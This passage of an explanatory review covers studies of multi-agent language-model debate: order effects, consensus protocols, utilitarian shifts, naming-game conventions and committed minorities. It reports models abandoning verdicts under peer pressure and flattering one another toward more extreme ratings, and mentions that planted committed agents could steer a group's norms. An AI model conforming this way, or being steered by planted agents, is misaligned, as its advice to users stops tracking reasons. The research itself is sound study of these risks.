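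Order effects also occur on questions with an answer key. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one take turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then decided the group's answer by majority vote. When the two sides would have disagreed if asked alone and the group settled on one side's answer, the stronger model prevailed in 79.8% of cases if it spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last. When the stronger model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its share by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points.

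Xu and colleagues could tell which order was better because they knew the right answers. Ana's case has no known right answer, so nobody can say whether Claude or GPT should speak first. A designer can at least have every agent record a verdict before reading the others' verdicts, and run the debate in more than one order. If the final verdict changes with the order, the consensus is an artifact of the protocol.

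### Changing the instructions

Sachdeva and van Nuenen rewrote one part of the instructions and repeated the simultaneous debates. The new version made consensus as important as correctness and let a model change its verdict to reach agreement, as long as the new verdict was not blatantly wrong. GPT then changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and about 18 times as often against Gemini, but still less often than either opponent did.

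According to Sachdeva and van Nuenen, consensus did not rise much, because models often moved to different verdicts and sometimes swapped positions. Models can swap when they answer simultaneously. If GPT clears Ana and Gemini blames her, and each then tries to accommodate the other, they disagree again with the roles reversed. But their figures show a clear effect for GPT and Gemini, which failed to agree in 7.3% of disputes under the new instructions, down from 17.4%. For Claude and GPT, the rate fell from 9.4% to 6.2%. It rose only for Claude and Gemini, from 11.5% to 12.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

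A third, adversarial set of instructions raised the failure rates to between 15.4% and 23.9%. Changing a few sentences in the prompt could more than triple the rate at which GPT and Gemini failed to agree, even with the same models and disputes.

### Shared reasons or borrowed wording

To find out whether the models agreed on more than verdicts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the values in their explanations. They drew up a list of 48 values from 276 that Anthropic researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each explanation with up to five values from the list.

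They measured the overlap between two explanations with the Jaccard index, which is the number of values the explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one explanation of Ana's case is labeled with honesty, trust and empathy, and another with honesty, trust, autonomy and emotional safety, they share two of five values, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4. Two explanations with five values each have an index of 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three.

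The index rose by 30% to 60% between the first and last rounds in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, and by 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. The largest rise, for Claude and Gemini, was from 0.27 to 0.43, which is only about one more shared value per pair of explanations.

The models' explanations converged far more in debates that reached consensus than in those that didn't. Each model reads the other's text before writing again, but exposure to the other's vocabulary can't be the main cause, because the debates without consensus ran for the full four rounds and their models had read at least as much of each other's text. The pattern also held when GPT-5 did the labelling.

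A better explanation is that the reasons follow the verdict. The index averaged between 0.42 and 0.48 across all the rounds in which two models agreed, most of which were first rounds, where neither model had read the other's response. Pairs that reached consensus through debate ended between 0.42 and 0.45, so debate left them with no more in common than two models that agreed from the start. A model that switches to clearing the poster will probably cite the poster's autonomy, because autonomy is a natural reason for that verdict. The figures don't show whether the value caused the switch or the model cited it afterwards as a justification.

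The same doubt applies to what Sachdeva and van Nuenen call inherited values. A value is inherited if a model starts to cite it after changing its verdict and its opponent had cited it in round one. Claude and Gemini often inherited personal liberty from GPT, while GPT most often inherited empathy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these as the most convincing values in the debates, but liberty may instead have spread because the other models adopted GPT's verdicts. It is also easy to change how often a model cites a value. When the instructions told the models to emphasise empathy, the share of GPT's messages that invoked it rose from about a quarter to nearly half.

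One transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has been persuaded or has run out of ways to disagree. A man in Britain refuses to spend his house savings on a trip to Disney in Florida, and his girlfriend calls his refusal a dealbreaker. Gemini, speaking first, blames the girlfriend. Claude blames nobody, because the couple want different things, and GPT agrees with Claude. Gemini keeps its verdict in round two, then decides that both are at fault because the man has not looked for a compromise. In round four, though no new fact has come up, Gemini says it is "reverting" to blaming nobody, a verdict it had never given, and repeats Claude's original reason.

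Reasons can also drop out of a discussion as agreement grows. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) took contested disputes from the same Reddit community, gave each agent some of the facts and a starting opinion, and tracked the facts whose omission could change the judgement. After three rounds, the final messages of a GPT-4.1 group together contained only 35% to 47% of these facts, depending on whose messages each agent could read. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 groups kept 77% to 78%. A fact that goes unmentioned in the last round may still have influenced the verdict, so these figures probably overstate the loss. But they show that the final messages can be a poor record of the case, particularly with the older GPT-4.1.

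### From 6% to 95% consensus

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez ran 100 stakeholder debates under four protocols, using five scenarios chosen for their sharp conflicts of interest. Three agents spoke for the person making a decision, the person it affects most and a third party. Before debating, each agent wrote a first-person account of who was involved, what might follow, what was uncertain and what should be done. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-4o.

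| Protocol | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate for three rounds and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may propose new actions, and a moderator may suggest a synthesis | 9% |
| Agents accept the synthesis, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator merges all the requested changes into one proposal, and agents vote yes or no | 95% |

In the third protocol, no agent rejected the synthesis outright, but the agents could not reach full consensus because each requested a different change. The moderator then wrote a second proposal that addressed almost all the requests, and 78 of 82 debates ended with three votes in favour. Cooper and Velásquez conclude that agents revise their positions once someone addresses their objections.

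That may be right, but in the fourth protocol the proposal was better and agents could also no longer accept it with changes. An agent with one small reservation could express it in the third protocol but had to vote yes or no in the fourth. Putting the first synthesis to a yes-or-no vote as well would separate the two effects. If most agents accepted it, the change in voting options would explain most of the difference in acceptance.

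The 95% also leaves out 18 debates that never reached the vote because they produced no synthesis. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 78%. In a second set of 60 debates on 30 everyday dilemmas, 22 groups agreed before a vote and 35 of the other 38 agreed in the vote, again 95% in total. But in a later comparison on 30 dilemmas, with different models, the same protocol produced full consensus in only 52% of debates. Agents simply told to think step by step reached it in 63%, so the narrative accounts don't seem to be what produces consensus. It is unclear why the rate fell so far. The moderator is probably not the reason, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original scenarios made almost no difference.

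Consensus rates from different protocols can also measure different things. In the Reddit debates, agreement means that the models chose the same verdict out of five. In the final vote here, it means that three agents would accept a proposal, perhaps for different reasons and with different ideas of what would be best. This second kind of agreement is easier to reach and may be enough for a practical decision, but it would be poor training data for a model meant to learn which action is right.

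Cooper and Velásquez add in their ethics statement that convergence in such a procedure "is not stakeholder consent". All four votes against the merged proposals came from agents speaking for the affected person or the third party, in scenarios about a pharmaceutical whistleblower and an engineer of self-driving cars. In those cases, meeting one party's request damaged another's interests. These objections may be more useful to a decision-maker than the 242 votes in favour, because they show who would lose from the compromise.

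## How discussion shifts a group's moral judgements

In the Reddit debates, the joint verdict was usually one that a model had given at the start, so the opening verdicts and each model's tendency to keep its verdict were a fair guide to the result. But a group can also settle on a judgement that none of its members held alone. Three studies, all with models from 2024 and 2025, compared the judgements models gave alone with those they gave after a discussion.

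### Copies of one model accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, a model wrote an argument and rated the decision in the story from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and a final rating, on the assumption that the others would not see it. A copy that had only gone along with the group could return to its own view at this stage, although its prompt still contained the whole discussion.

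In the main set of dilemmas, someone can harm one person to help many. In the personal dilemmas, the harm is direct. For example, a doctor considers poisoning a patient who plans to infect others with a deadly disease. In the impersonal version, the doctor would instead press a hospital override that ends the patient's life automatically.

In personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8, a shift that Keshmirian and colleagues call a utilitarian boost. If a lone model rated a case 5 or more in 20% of trials, a shift of this size would raise the figure to 31%. Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly from each other. Discussion didn't significantly change ratings in impersonal dilemmas.

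In the one discussion printed in full, two agents consider a parent in an occupied territory who must hand over one of two children to a doctor whose experiments are fatal, or the doctor will take both. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2 and the second at 3. The ratings then climb to 6, and one agent goes up to 7 in the private reflections. Neither agent lowers its rating during the discussion. The first message already contains the main considerations, that the parent acts under duress and can save one child. The agents later repeat both at length, add the parent's "moral resilience" and potential for personal growth, and treat the complexity of the case as a reason for a higher score.

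The shift is less consistent when the choice is between acting and not acting. One of the study's examples of a harmful omission is not telling a close friend about a partner's betrayal, which is what Ana would be doing if she stayed silent. After discussion, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 were less willing to accept such omissions, while groups of Qwen2.5 were more willing. Discussion might therefore push one panel towards advising Ana to tell her friend and another towards advising silence, even if both had the same facts.

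### Consequences, norms or a readiness to act

A group might give the poisoning doctor a higher rating because it cares more about the people saved, cares less about the rule against killing, or has simply become more willing to approve of action. Keshmirian and colleagues used two instruments from psychology to tell these explanations apart.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale uses people's agreement with a set of statements to measure two attitudes. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt someone for a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everybody, even when this requires personal sacrifice. A person can score high on one and low on the other. For example, someone might give half of their income to distant strangers but never be willing to torture a prisoner to save lives.

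The second instrument is the CNI model, which the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed. It treats a choice as the result of three probabilities. With probability C, a person decides by the consequences. If not, the person follows the moral norm with probability N. If neither settles the matter, the person does nothing with probability I. When acting would break a norm but bring the best outcome, the chance of acting is

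C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.2 and N and I are both 0.5, the chance of acting is 40%. It rises to 50% if C goes up to a third, but also if either N or I falls to 0.25, so we can't tell from this type of case which of them changed. When acting breaks a norm and also makes things worse, the first C drops out of the formula and the chance of acting starts at 20%. It falls to 17% if the person has become more sensitive to consequences, but rises to 30% if either N or I has fallen. Cases in which a norm demands action can then distinguish a fall in N from a fall in I, because weaker sensitivity to norms makes action less likely there, while a weaker preference for inaction makes it more likely.

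Studies of human groups had already found a utilitarian boost. In 2025, Rokosz and colleagues applied the CNI model to it and found that people in groups became more sensitive to consequences, while their sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction stayed the same.

The AI groups varied more. The table shows each model's overall shift, its change in instrumental harm, and the profile that Keshmirian and colleagues assigned to it in a later conference poster.

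| Model | Odds of a higher rating, group against solo | Instrumental harm | Profile in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 | More accepting | Favours the best outcome only within moral norms |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 | No clear change | Readier to act when acting brings more benefit |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 | More accepting | Favours the best outcome even against norms |
| QwQ | 2.0 | More accepting | Readier to act when acting brings more benefit |
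| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 | More accepting | Little change outside personal dilemmas |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 (not significant in pairs) | More accepting | More impartial and more focused on outcomes |

The models' profiles are much less certain than the shift itself. Gemma 3 supposedly stays within moral norms, yet it shows the largest shift and the largest rise in instrumental harm. GPT-4.1's profile changed between versions of the study. The preprint described the model as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the gain is high. The preprint's text also reports an overall increase in impartial beneficence, but its table lists significant decreases for three models and no significant increase for any.

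The preprint also gives ratings for four types of case rather than estimates of C, N and I. When Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the models, the only significant rise was in cases where acting brings the most benefit and respects the norm. They read this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in human groups. But greater respect for norms or less preference for inaction would produce the same rise, because all three favour acting in such a case. The safest conclusion is the one Keshmirian and colleagues give in the published version's abstract, that AI groups show diverse profiles and human groups a single one.

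### Ensembles in a ring and around a supervisor

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether single models' answers predict a group's answers. They used 90 statements that extend the Oxford scale and six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Agents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 and gave a one-sentence reason.

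The researchers arranged the agents in four ways. In the first, six copies of one model spoke in turn and read everything in a shared chat. The second used the same format with six different models. In the third, the six different models communicated only with a supervisor, which summarised the others' answers and tried to bring about agreement. The fourth had a hostile supervisor that tried to talk the agents out of their first answers. Each discussion lasted four rounds, and they repeated it 12 times per statement with new agents.

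The comparison is fairer than usual because the models answering alone received the same prompt as the groups, including the statement that they were part of a group. The first model to answer in each ring, which had not yet read any other answers, also gave much the same ratings as the models alone. Differences in the final round must therefore come from the discussion.

Groups made up only of DeepSeek agents or only of Llama agents, in particular, gave more answers at the ends of the scale than the same models did alone, as if the agents had encouraged one another to take a firmer stand. Mixed groups' answers also differed from the average of their members' individual answers.

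The differences were mostly small, however. Erisken and colleagues measured them with a statistic on which 0 means no difference, and for same-model groups it was at most 0.12 in 11 of 12 comparisons. Several differences were still statistically significant, partly because the test counted the six agents in a discussion as independent observations. But the test compares whether one set of ratings is generally higher than another, so it can miss a drift to both ends of the scale, where the movements up and down cancel out.

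The largest difference for mixed groups, 0.42, was on instrumental harm. On the usual reading of the test statistics, these groups accepted harm less than their members did alone, the opposite of what Keshmirian and colleagues found for copies of one model. The later poster by Keshmirian and colleagues helps to reconcile the two results. In it, pairs of different models moved away from utilitarian verdicts by about as much as pairs of copies moved towards them. The direction of the shift therefore depends partly on which models are in the group.

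The shift also depends on how the question is worded. One original statement is that causing people extreme pain in an experiment is morally correct if this guarantees a painkiller for millions. Erisken and colleagues also presented the reverse, that letting the millions suffer is correct, and flipped the rating scale so that a consistent judge would give the same number both times. On instrumental harm, most single models gave very different numbers for the two wordings, and some moved from one side of neutral to the other. With the reversed wording, the mixed groups' shift on harm disappeared, and their smaller shift on impartial beneficence appears to have changed direction.

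*MAEBE* provides good evidence that discussion changes agents' answers, but the claim that the answers agents give alone don't predict the group's is too strong. They predicted the group's answers reasonably well for most same-model groups on the original questions, but poorly for mixed groups judging harm. An engineer would not know beforehand which of these situations applied.

### Debated verdicts and pooled first votes

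In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues compared verdicts reached through debate with a human standard. The paper is an undated draft on one author's website and cites work from September 2025. It names no journal or conference, so its figures deserve more caution than those of the other two studies.

The standard comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Todorov and colleagues gave 1,000 such dilemmas to five models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek. Each model first voted alone. If the votes differed, the models debated in random order for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous in 94.7% of dilemmas.

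The measure is the average marginal component effect, which *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature of the scenario changes and the others stay the same. For humans against animals, 1 would mean always sparing the humans and 0 would mean no preference. Todorov and colleagues calculated this effect for nine features and averaged the distances from the human results. The debated verdicts were farther from human preferences than the pooled first votes, with an average distance of 0.315 compared with 0.209.

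They call the cause debate-induced extremisation, meaning that the models settled on simple rules such as always saving humans. Van Duijn and colleagues note that single models already tend to hold almost absolute preferences where people are divided. Debate adds to this, as the choice between humans and animals shows. Before the debate, the models' values ran from 0.14 for Llama to 1.00 for Grok, averaging 0.61, close to the human value of about 0.6. Afterwards, every model was at 0.95 or above.

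The average was close to the human value because the models disagreed with one another, rather than because each had a moderate view. A debate that ends in one verdict per dilemma removes the disagreement that pooling keeps. A simple majority of the first votes would also have removed much of it, without any debate, and would have been a fairer comparison. The average of the models' individual distances from human preferences changed less than the headline figures, rising from 0.277 to 0.313. This rise was entirely due to Qwen, which started closest to humans at 0.111 and ended at 0.320. The other four moved slightly closer on average.

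The draft may also have the wrong sign for the feature that records whether pedestrians are obeying the law. Its figures show that the models strongly preferred to spare pedestrians who were breaking the law, but in a sample debate four of the five argued for sparing those who obey it. If the sign is wrong, correcting it would lower both headline figures by about 0.08 and would not change the gap between them.

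The draft attributes the convergence to "minority-to-majority persuasion". This refers to agents switching from the minority side to the majority side, not to minorities winning over majorities. The odds of switching were about 27 times as high for agents that began in the minority as for those that began in the majority. Some of this is built into the procedure, since a debate that continues until everyone agrees can end soonest if the smaller side gives way. In the sample debate, Qwen alone wants to spare three children who crossed on red over three elderly people who crossed on green. By the second round, Grok and Llama mention that most agents oppose this choice, and Qwen eventually joins the majority.

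Pooled votes can also be a biased standard. *Wisdom from Diversity*, a study of how people and models judge headlines, found that models tend to make the same errors as each other, far more than people do. Only a minority of the models showed a gender bias individually, but the models' combined judgement was significantly biased. Pooling therefore protects a group against individual models' accidental errors but not against shared ones.

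### What drives the shift

Psychologists have long known that discussion among like-minded people can strengthen their existing beliefs. This would explain the drift to the ends of the scale in *MAEBE* and some of the hardening in the Moral Machine debates, but it is a poor explanation of the utilitarian boost. When the six models answered alone, their average ratings for personal dilemmas were between 2.66 and 3.56, all on the disapproving side of 4, so strengthening their existing views should have pushed the ratings down. In a further experiment, Keshmirian and colleagues told both agents in a pair to reason from duties, and these pairs also became more utilitarian during the discussion.

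Pressure to agree is the best explanation for the Moral Machine debates, where being outnumbered was the strongest predictor of a switch. It explains less about pairs of identical copies, which have no majority to join, and where pressure to agree would bring the two ratings together without raising both. The evidence from *MAEBE* is mixed. A judge model labelled 62.8% of the relevant Claude responses as changing under peer pressure, 42.7% of Llama's, 4.3% of DeepSeek's and 0.2% of Gemini's. If peer pressure caused the drift to the extremes, Claude should have drifted most and DeepSeek hardly at all, yet DeepSeek was one of the two models that drifted most clearly. The label is also too broad, because the judge's instructions list "others make a good point" as a sign of peer pressure, when an agent that says this may be responding to a good argument.

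Persuasion is a more likely explanation for the utilitarian boost, provided that it includes persuasion by bad arguments. In the wartime transcript, the agents push the discussion in one direction by treating each further complication as an excuse for the parent. A lone model writes one such argument, while two copies keep adding them for six rounds, each praising the other's last contribution before adding its own. This is an interpretation of a single transcript, and Keshmirian and colleagues did not find in their text analysis which features of the arguments cause the shift. An automatic classifier found approval in 33% of group arguments and 12% of solo ones, but it may have picked up the agents' compliments to one another. When one agent reasoned from duties and the other from consequences, however, the pair moved away from utilitarian verdicts.

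*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models alone on 27 dilemmas and found that versions that reason at length were more decisive and could depart further from human norms. To check whether longer reasoning could explain the utilitarian boost in groups, Keshmirian and colleagues had one model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. According to a third-party summary of the published paper by Papernotes, the boost disappeared in this condition. If the summary is accurate, the boost depends on having a second speaker, even when that speaker is a copy of the first.

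Summaries can distort a discussion too. In a transcript from *MAEBE*, agents consider whether people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. The supervisor announces a consensus after three answers, and within a round its summaries have changed the question from equal sharing to balancing compassion and self-preservation. By the end, the agents write that one's own survival comes first and that helping others is a conditional duty. Yet they give a 5, meaning they slightly agree with a duty to share equally, so their reasons no longer address the question they are scoring. But loss of detail in summaries can't be the general cause of shifts in judgement, because the utilitarian boost appeared among agents that read one another's messages in full.

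The three studies need more than one explanation. The data favour majority pressure when different models vote between two options, and mutual encouragement when copies of one model rate a case on a scale. A secret ballot weakens majority pressure but would do little when two copies sincerely persuade each other to give a higher rating. In that case, it is more promising to pair an agent with one that runs on another model or argues from another moral theory.

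### When a shift would be an improvement

A utilitarian could welcome the first study's results. In the wartime dilemma, refusing to choose saves nobody, and many non-utilitarians would agree that the parent may save one child. On this view, the lone agent's rating of 2 was a mistake, perhaps an automatic response learned in safety training, and discussion corrected it.

The Moral Machine figures support a similar reply. Before the debate, the models preferred to spare people of high social status about as strongly as the human participants did. Debate roughly halved this preference. The change counts as a loss of alignment on the distance measure, but many people would call it moral progress. Todorov and colleagues accept the general point and do not claim that the verdicts reached after debate were morally worse. They also note that their human figures come from individuals, since nobody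 has collected Moral Machine decisions from people who had deliberated first. If human groups moved in the same direction after discussion, that would be some evidence that the models were responding to reasons.

To show that discussion improves moral judgements, researchers would need a sign of quality other than agreement or closeness to an average. One test is whether ratings change when an agent raises a new and relevant consideration and stay the same when an agent repeats an old one. The ratings in the wartime transcript mostly fail this test, because they keep rising after the agents have raised the important considerations. Researchers could also plant a bad argument and see whether the group rejects it.

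People affected by a decision can judge the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of common ground for people with different views. Those people can then say whether a statement captures what they share. A group of AI agents talking among themselves lacks this check.

If discussion brings agents closer to a considered view, it should also make their answers depend less on how a question is phrased. This can be tested without human participants. In Erisken and colleagues' data, four rounds of discussion made the agents agree with one another, but the groups' preferences about the painkiller experiment still shifted substantially when the wording was reversed, much as those of single models did.

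## Conventions that form among agents with no preference of their own

The models in the Reddit and Moral Machine debates already favored some answers before they read one another's messages. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) removed such preferences by having agents choose between letters of the alphabet, none of which was better than another. Each group still came to share one letter, and groups settled on some letters far more often than others.

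### The naming game

The experiment is a version of the naming game, a standard model of how a population can settle on a shared word with nobody in charge. Ashery and colleagues usually ran it with 24 agents, all on the same model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points.

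The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the agent answers with the letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt doesn't mention a group, so the agents can't tell that their partner keeps changing. They have a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement across the population. The program shuffles the list of letters for each agent at every interaction, so agents can't match by taking the first letter.

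Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early interactions fail. An agent that has matched tends to repeat its letter with the next partner, and a partner that fails to match it tends to copy that letter. Several letters spread for a while, and then one takes over. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared a single letter by about round 15, while groups on Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. If a round has as many pairings as the group has agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had played about 30 times by then. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also converged in a similar number of rounds.

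### From an even start to a lopsided result

If all letters are equally good, each should win about equally often when researchers repeat the game. Sometimes an individual bias prevents this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A on their first move, and their groups settled on A. Testing one agent could reveal this bias.

Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, to look for a bias without this cause. Agents with an empty memory chose the two about equally often, but the groups chose one more often than the other.

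| Model | Agents choosing M on the first move | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The evidence is overwhelming for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, since a fair coin tossed 40 times would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

The cause is how agents respond to their memories, which Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1. In its second interaction, an agent almost always keeps its letter if it matched its partner's and switches to the partner's letter if it didn't. On average it still chooses M 48.7% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. By the third interaction, agents treat the two letters differently. The table shows how often an agent chooses the letter its last partner played. If the agent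 were neutral, the two columns would be the same.

| The agent's first two interactions | If the last partner played M | If the last partner played Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, with the agent switching letters in between | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The gap is largest in the first row. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M has failed twice, and usually switches to M. An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, switches to Q less than half the time. Averaged over these eight memories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3%, and the first row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%.

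A lean of six percentage points toward M is enough because the agents copy one another. If two agents each choose M 56.3% of the time, they match on M in about 32% of their meetings and on Q in about 19%. Agents repeat choices that have matched, so their next partners encounter M more often, and some switch to it. Agents meet at random, but the lean favors M in every group.

Fine-tuning probably isn't the cause. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurement with the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 and two random strings. The model had no preference between the strings at first, but by the second interaction it favoured one of them 63% of the time.

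### What a test of one agent misses

The usual way to check a model for bias is to ask fresh copies the same question many times. Here, 10,000 first moves by Llama 3.1 showed no preference. Checking the second interaction would have been misleading, because the agents leaned slightly towards Q but every group later settled on M. The preference for M appears only after particular sequences of failure, so tests on fresh copies miss it.

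A more thorough test of a single agent could still predict the result. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every memory it could have. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated populations of agents that followed these probabilities. The collective bias is therefore present in the model's responses across all possible memories, even though it doesn't appear in an agent's first answer. This test is practical only because the game is so small. In a moral debate, agents remember free text, and nobody can list every conversation they might have had.

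Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many with a social meaning. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference agents already had and sometimes created one where they had been neutral. It could also reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents tested alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

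Larger groups were more predictable. As the number of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, then 98% and finally 100%. A few chance early matches can lead a small group to settle on the less favoured word, but in a larger group these chance effects average out and the group's lean remains. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Adding agents to a panel should cancel out independent errors, but it would make errors caused by such a lean more consistent.

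Group size also affects whether the shared word passes Anagnou and Salge's test for a norm. At sizes where the outcome is certain, similar groups all settle on the same word, so that word fails the test.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

A committed minority is a subgroup that sticks to one option whatever the others do, and the critical mass is the smallest such minority that makes the whole group switch. To measure the critical mass, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, as if the group had agreed on it long ago. They then introduced agents that always played the other letter.

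| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with people, Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of about 25%. Claude's critical mass is close to that, but those of the other models range from a single agent to a two-thirds majority of the group. Claude is also the only model for which both letters were equally hard to overturn, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that its groups preferred M.

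Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one, and they explain the difference with basins of attraction. The state of the group is like a ball on a surface with two hollows, one for agreement on each letter. The hollow for M is wider, so more starting positions lead into it, and deeper, so the ball is harder to knock out. For Llama 3.1, the hollow for Q hardly exists, and a group that begins with everyone playing Q moves to M without any committed agents. A Llama 3 group that agrees on Q stays there if undisturbed, so its agreement can look secure, but one committed agent among 48 is enough to overturn it.

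The extreme figures need some caution. The 2% figure comes from three runs with agents that remembered only three interactions, whereas the other models had ten runs each and agents that remembered five. A shorter memory probably makes agents easier to convert, because a few meetings with a committed agent fill it. For most of the models, Ashery and colleagues also counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that follow the local majority and use no language model. In many of their set-ups, a committed minority that moved around the network always won if the simulation ran long enough. A minority that fails within 30 rounds might therefore succeed later.

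### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

The naming game is well known in social science, a field well represented in language models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the game's instructions and asked what the set-up reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the matched word as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. They also object that the program itself promotes agreement by narrowing an agent's options to the matched word after a match.

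The team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which describes the narrowing as a standard part of the game and points out that it treats all words alike, so it can't explain why one wins more often. They also asked several models whether the instructions described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that played as if it had one opponent and stuck to its first match would delay agreement in the group, because different pairs match on different letters.

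Flint Ashery and colleagues' argument from committed minorities is less convincing. They say that an agent following the textbook strategy would never abandon an established convention, but a player who understands coordination games would switch letters if its partners kept playing the other one. Their best evidence is the collective bias. Its strength and direction vary between models, and no textbook gives a reason to prefer M to Q, so prior knowledge may well explain why the agents coordinate but not which letter they settle on.

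An independent test has since confirmed the main finding for smaller models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with 24 agents, ten names and twelve open-weight models. Ten of the models formed conventions. At first, all agents saw the names in the same order, and they converged very fast. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the names for each agent, seven of eight models still converged in every run but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth converged in only two of three runs.

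With seven of the nine models tested, groups switched conventions when a committed minority made up 20% to 40% of the group. Groups on the other two models never switched, but the largest minority tried was 40%. Irrelevant details could also decide the outcome. Groups on the small model Phi-3 reached a convention in 90% of runs when the agents' persona was described in a sentence, and in none when the same information was in a table.

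### From letters to moral questions

Ashery and colleagues say that moral judgements, like greetings and language, can be conventional, and they treat agreement on a name as a general model of conventional behaviour. They conclude that developers should test alignment in groups of models as well as in single models. They also warn that an attacker could steer a group's norms by planting committed agents, although the same mechanism could spread beneficial norms. They describe the work as a first step and suggest studying conventions about gender and race next.

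Agreeing on a letter is very different from agreeing on a moral question. Settling on M harms nobody, so an agent has no reason to resist it. The game rewards agents for matching, whereas a moral adviser is supposed to find the right answer even if others disagree. The prompt asks what Player 1 should pick, so the choices may be forecasts rather than preferences. The results may also not apply to agents that researchers give values of their own.

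Each group also ran on a single model and paired its members at random. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested seven model families and found that when models are mixed, the stronger model's convention takes over. A mixed panel might therefore end up with one model's preference rather than a balance. Real agents would also meet some partners more often than others, which is why *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the game to social networks.

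De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer to moral questions. They used 100 pairs of opposed opinions, most of them political or social, such as rehabilitative against punitive justice, and nine models. There were no points. At each step, one agent saw a list of the opinions that all the others currently held and stated which one it wanted to support. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

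P = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

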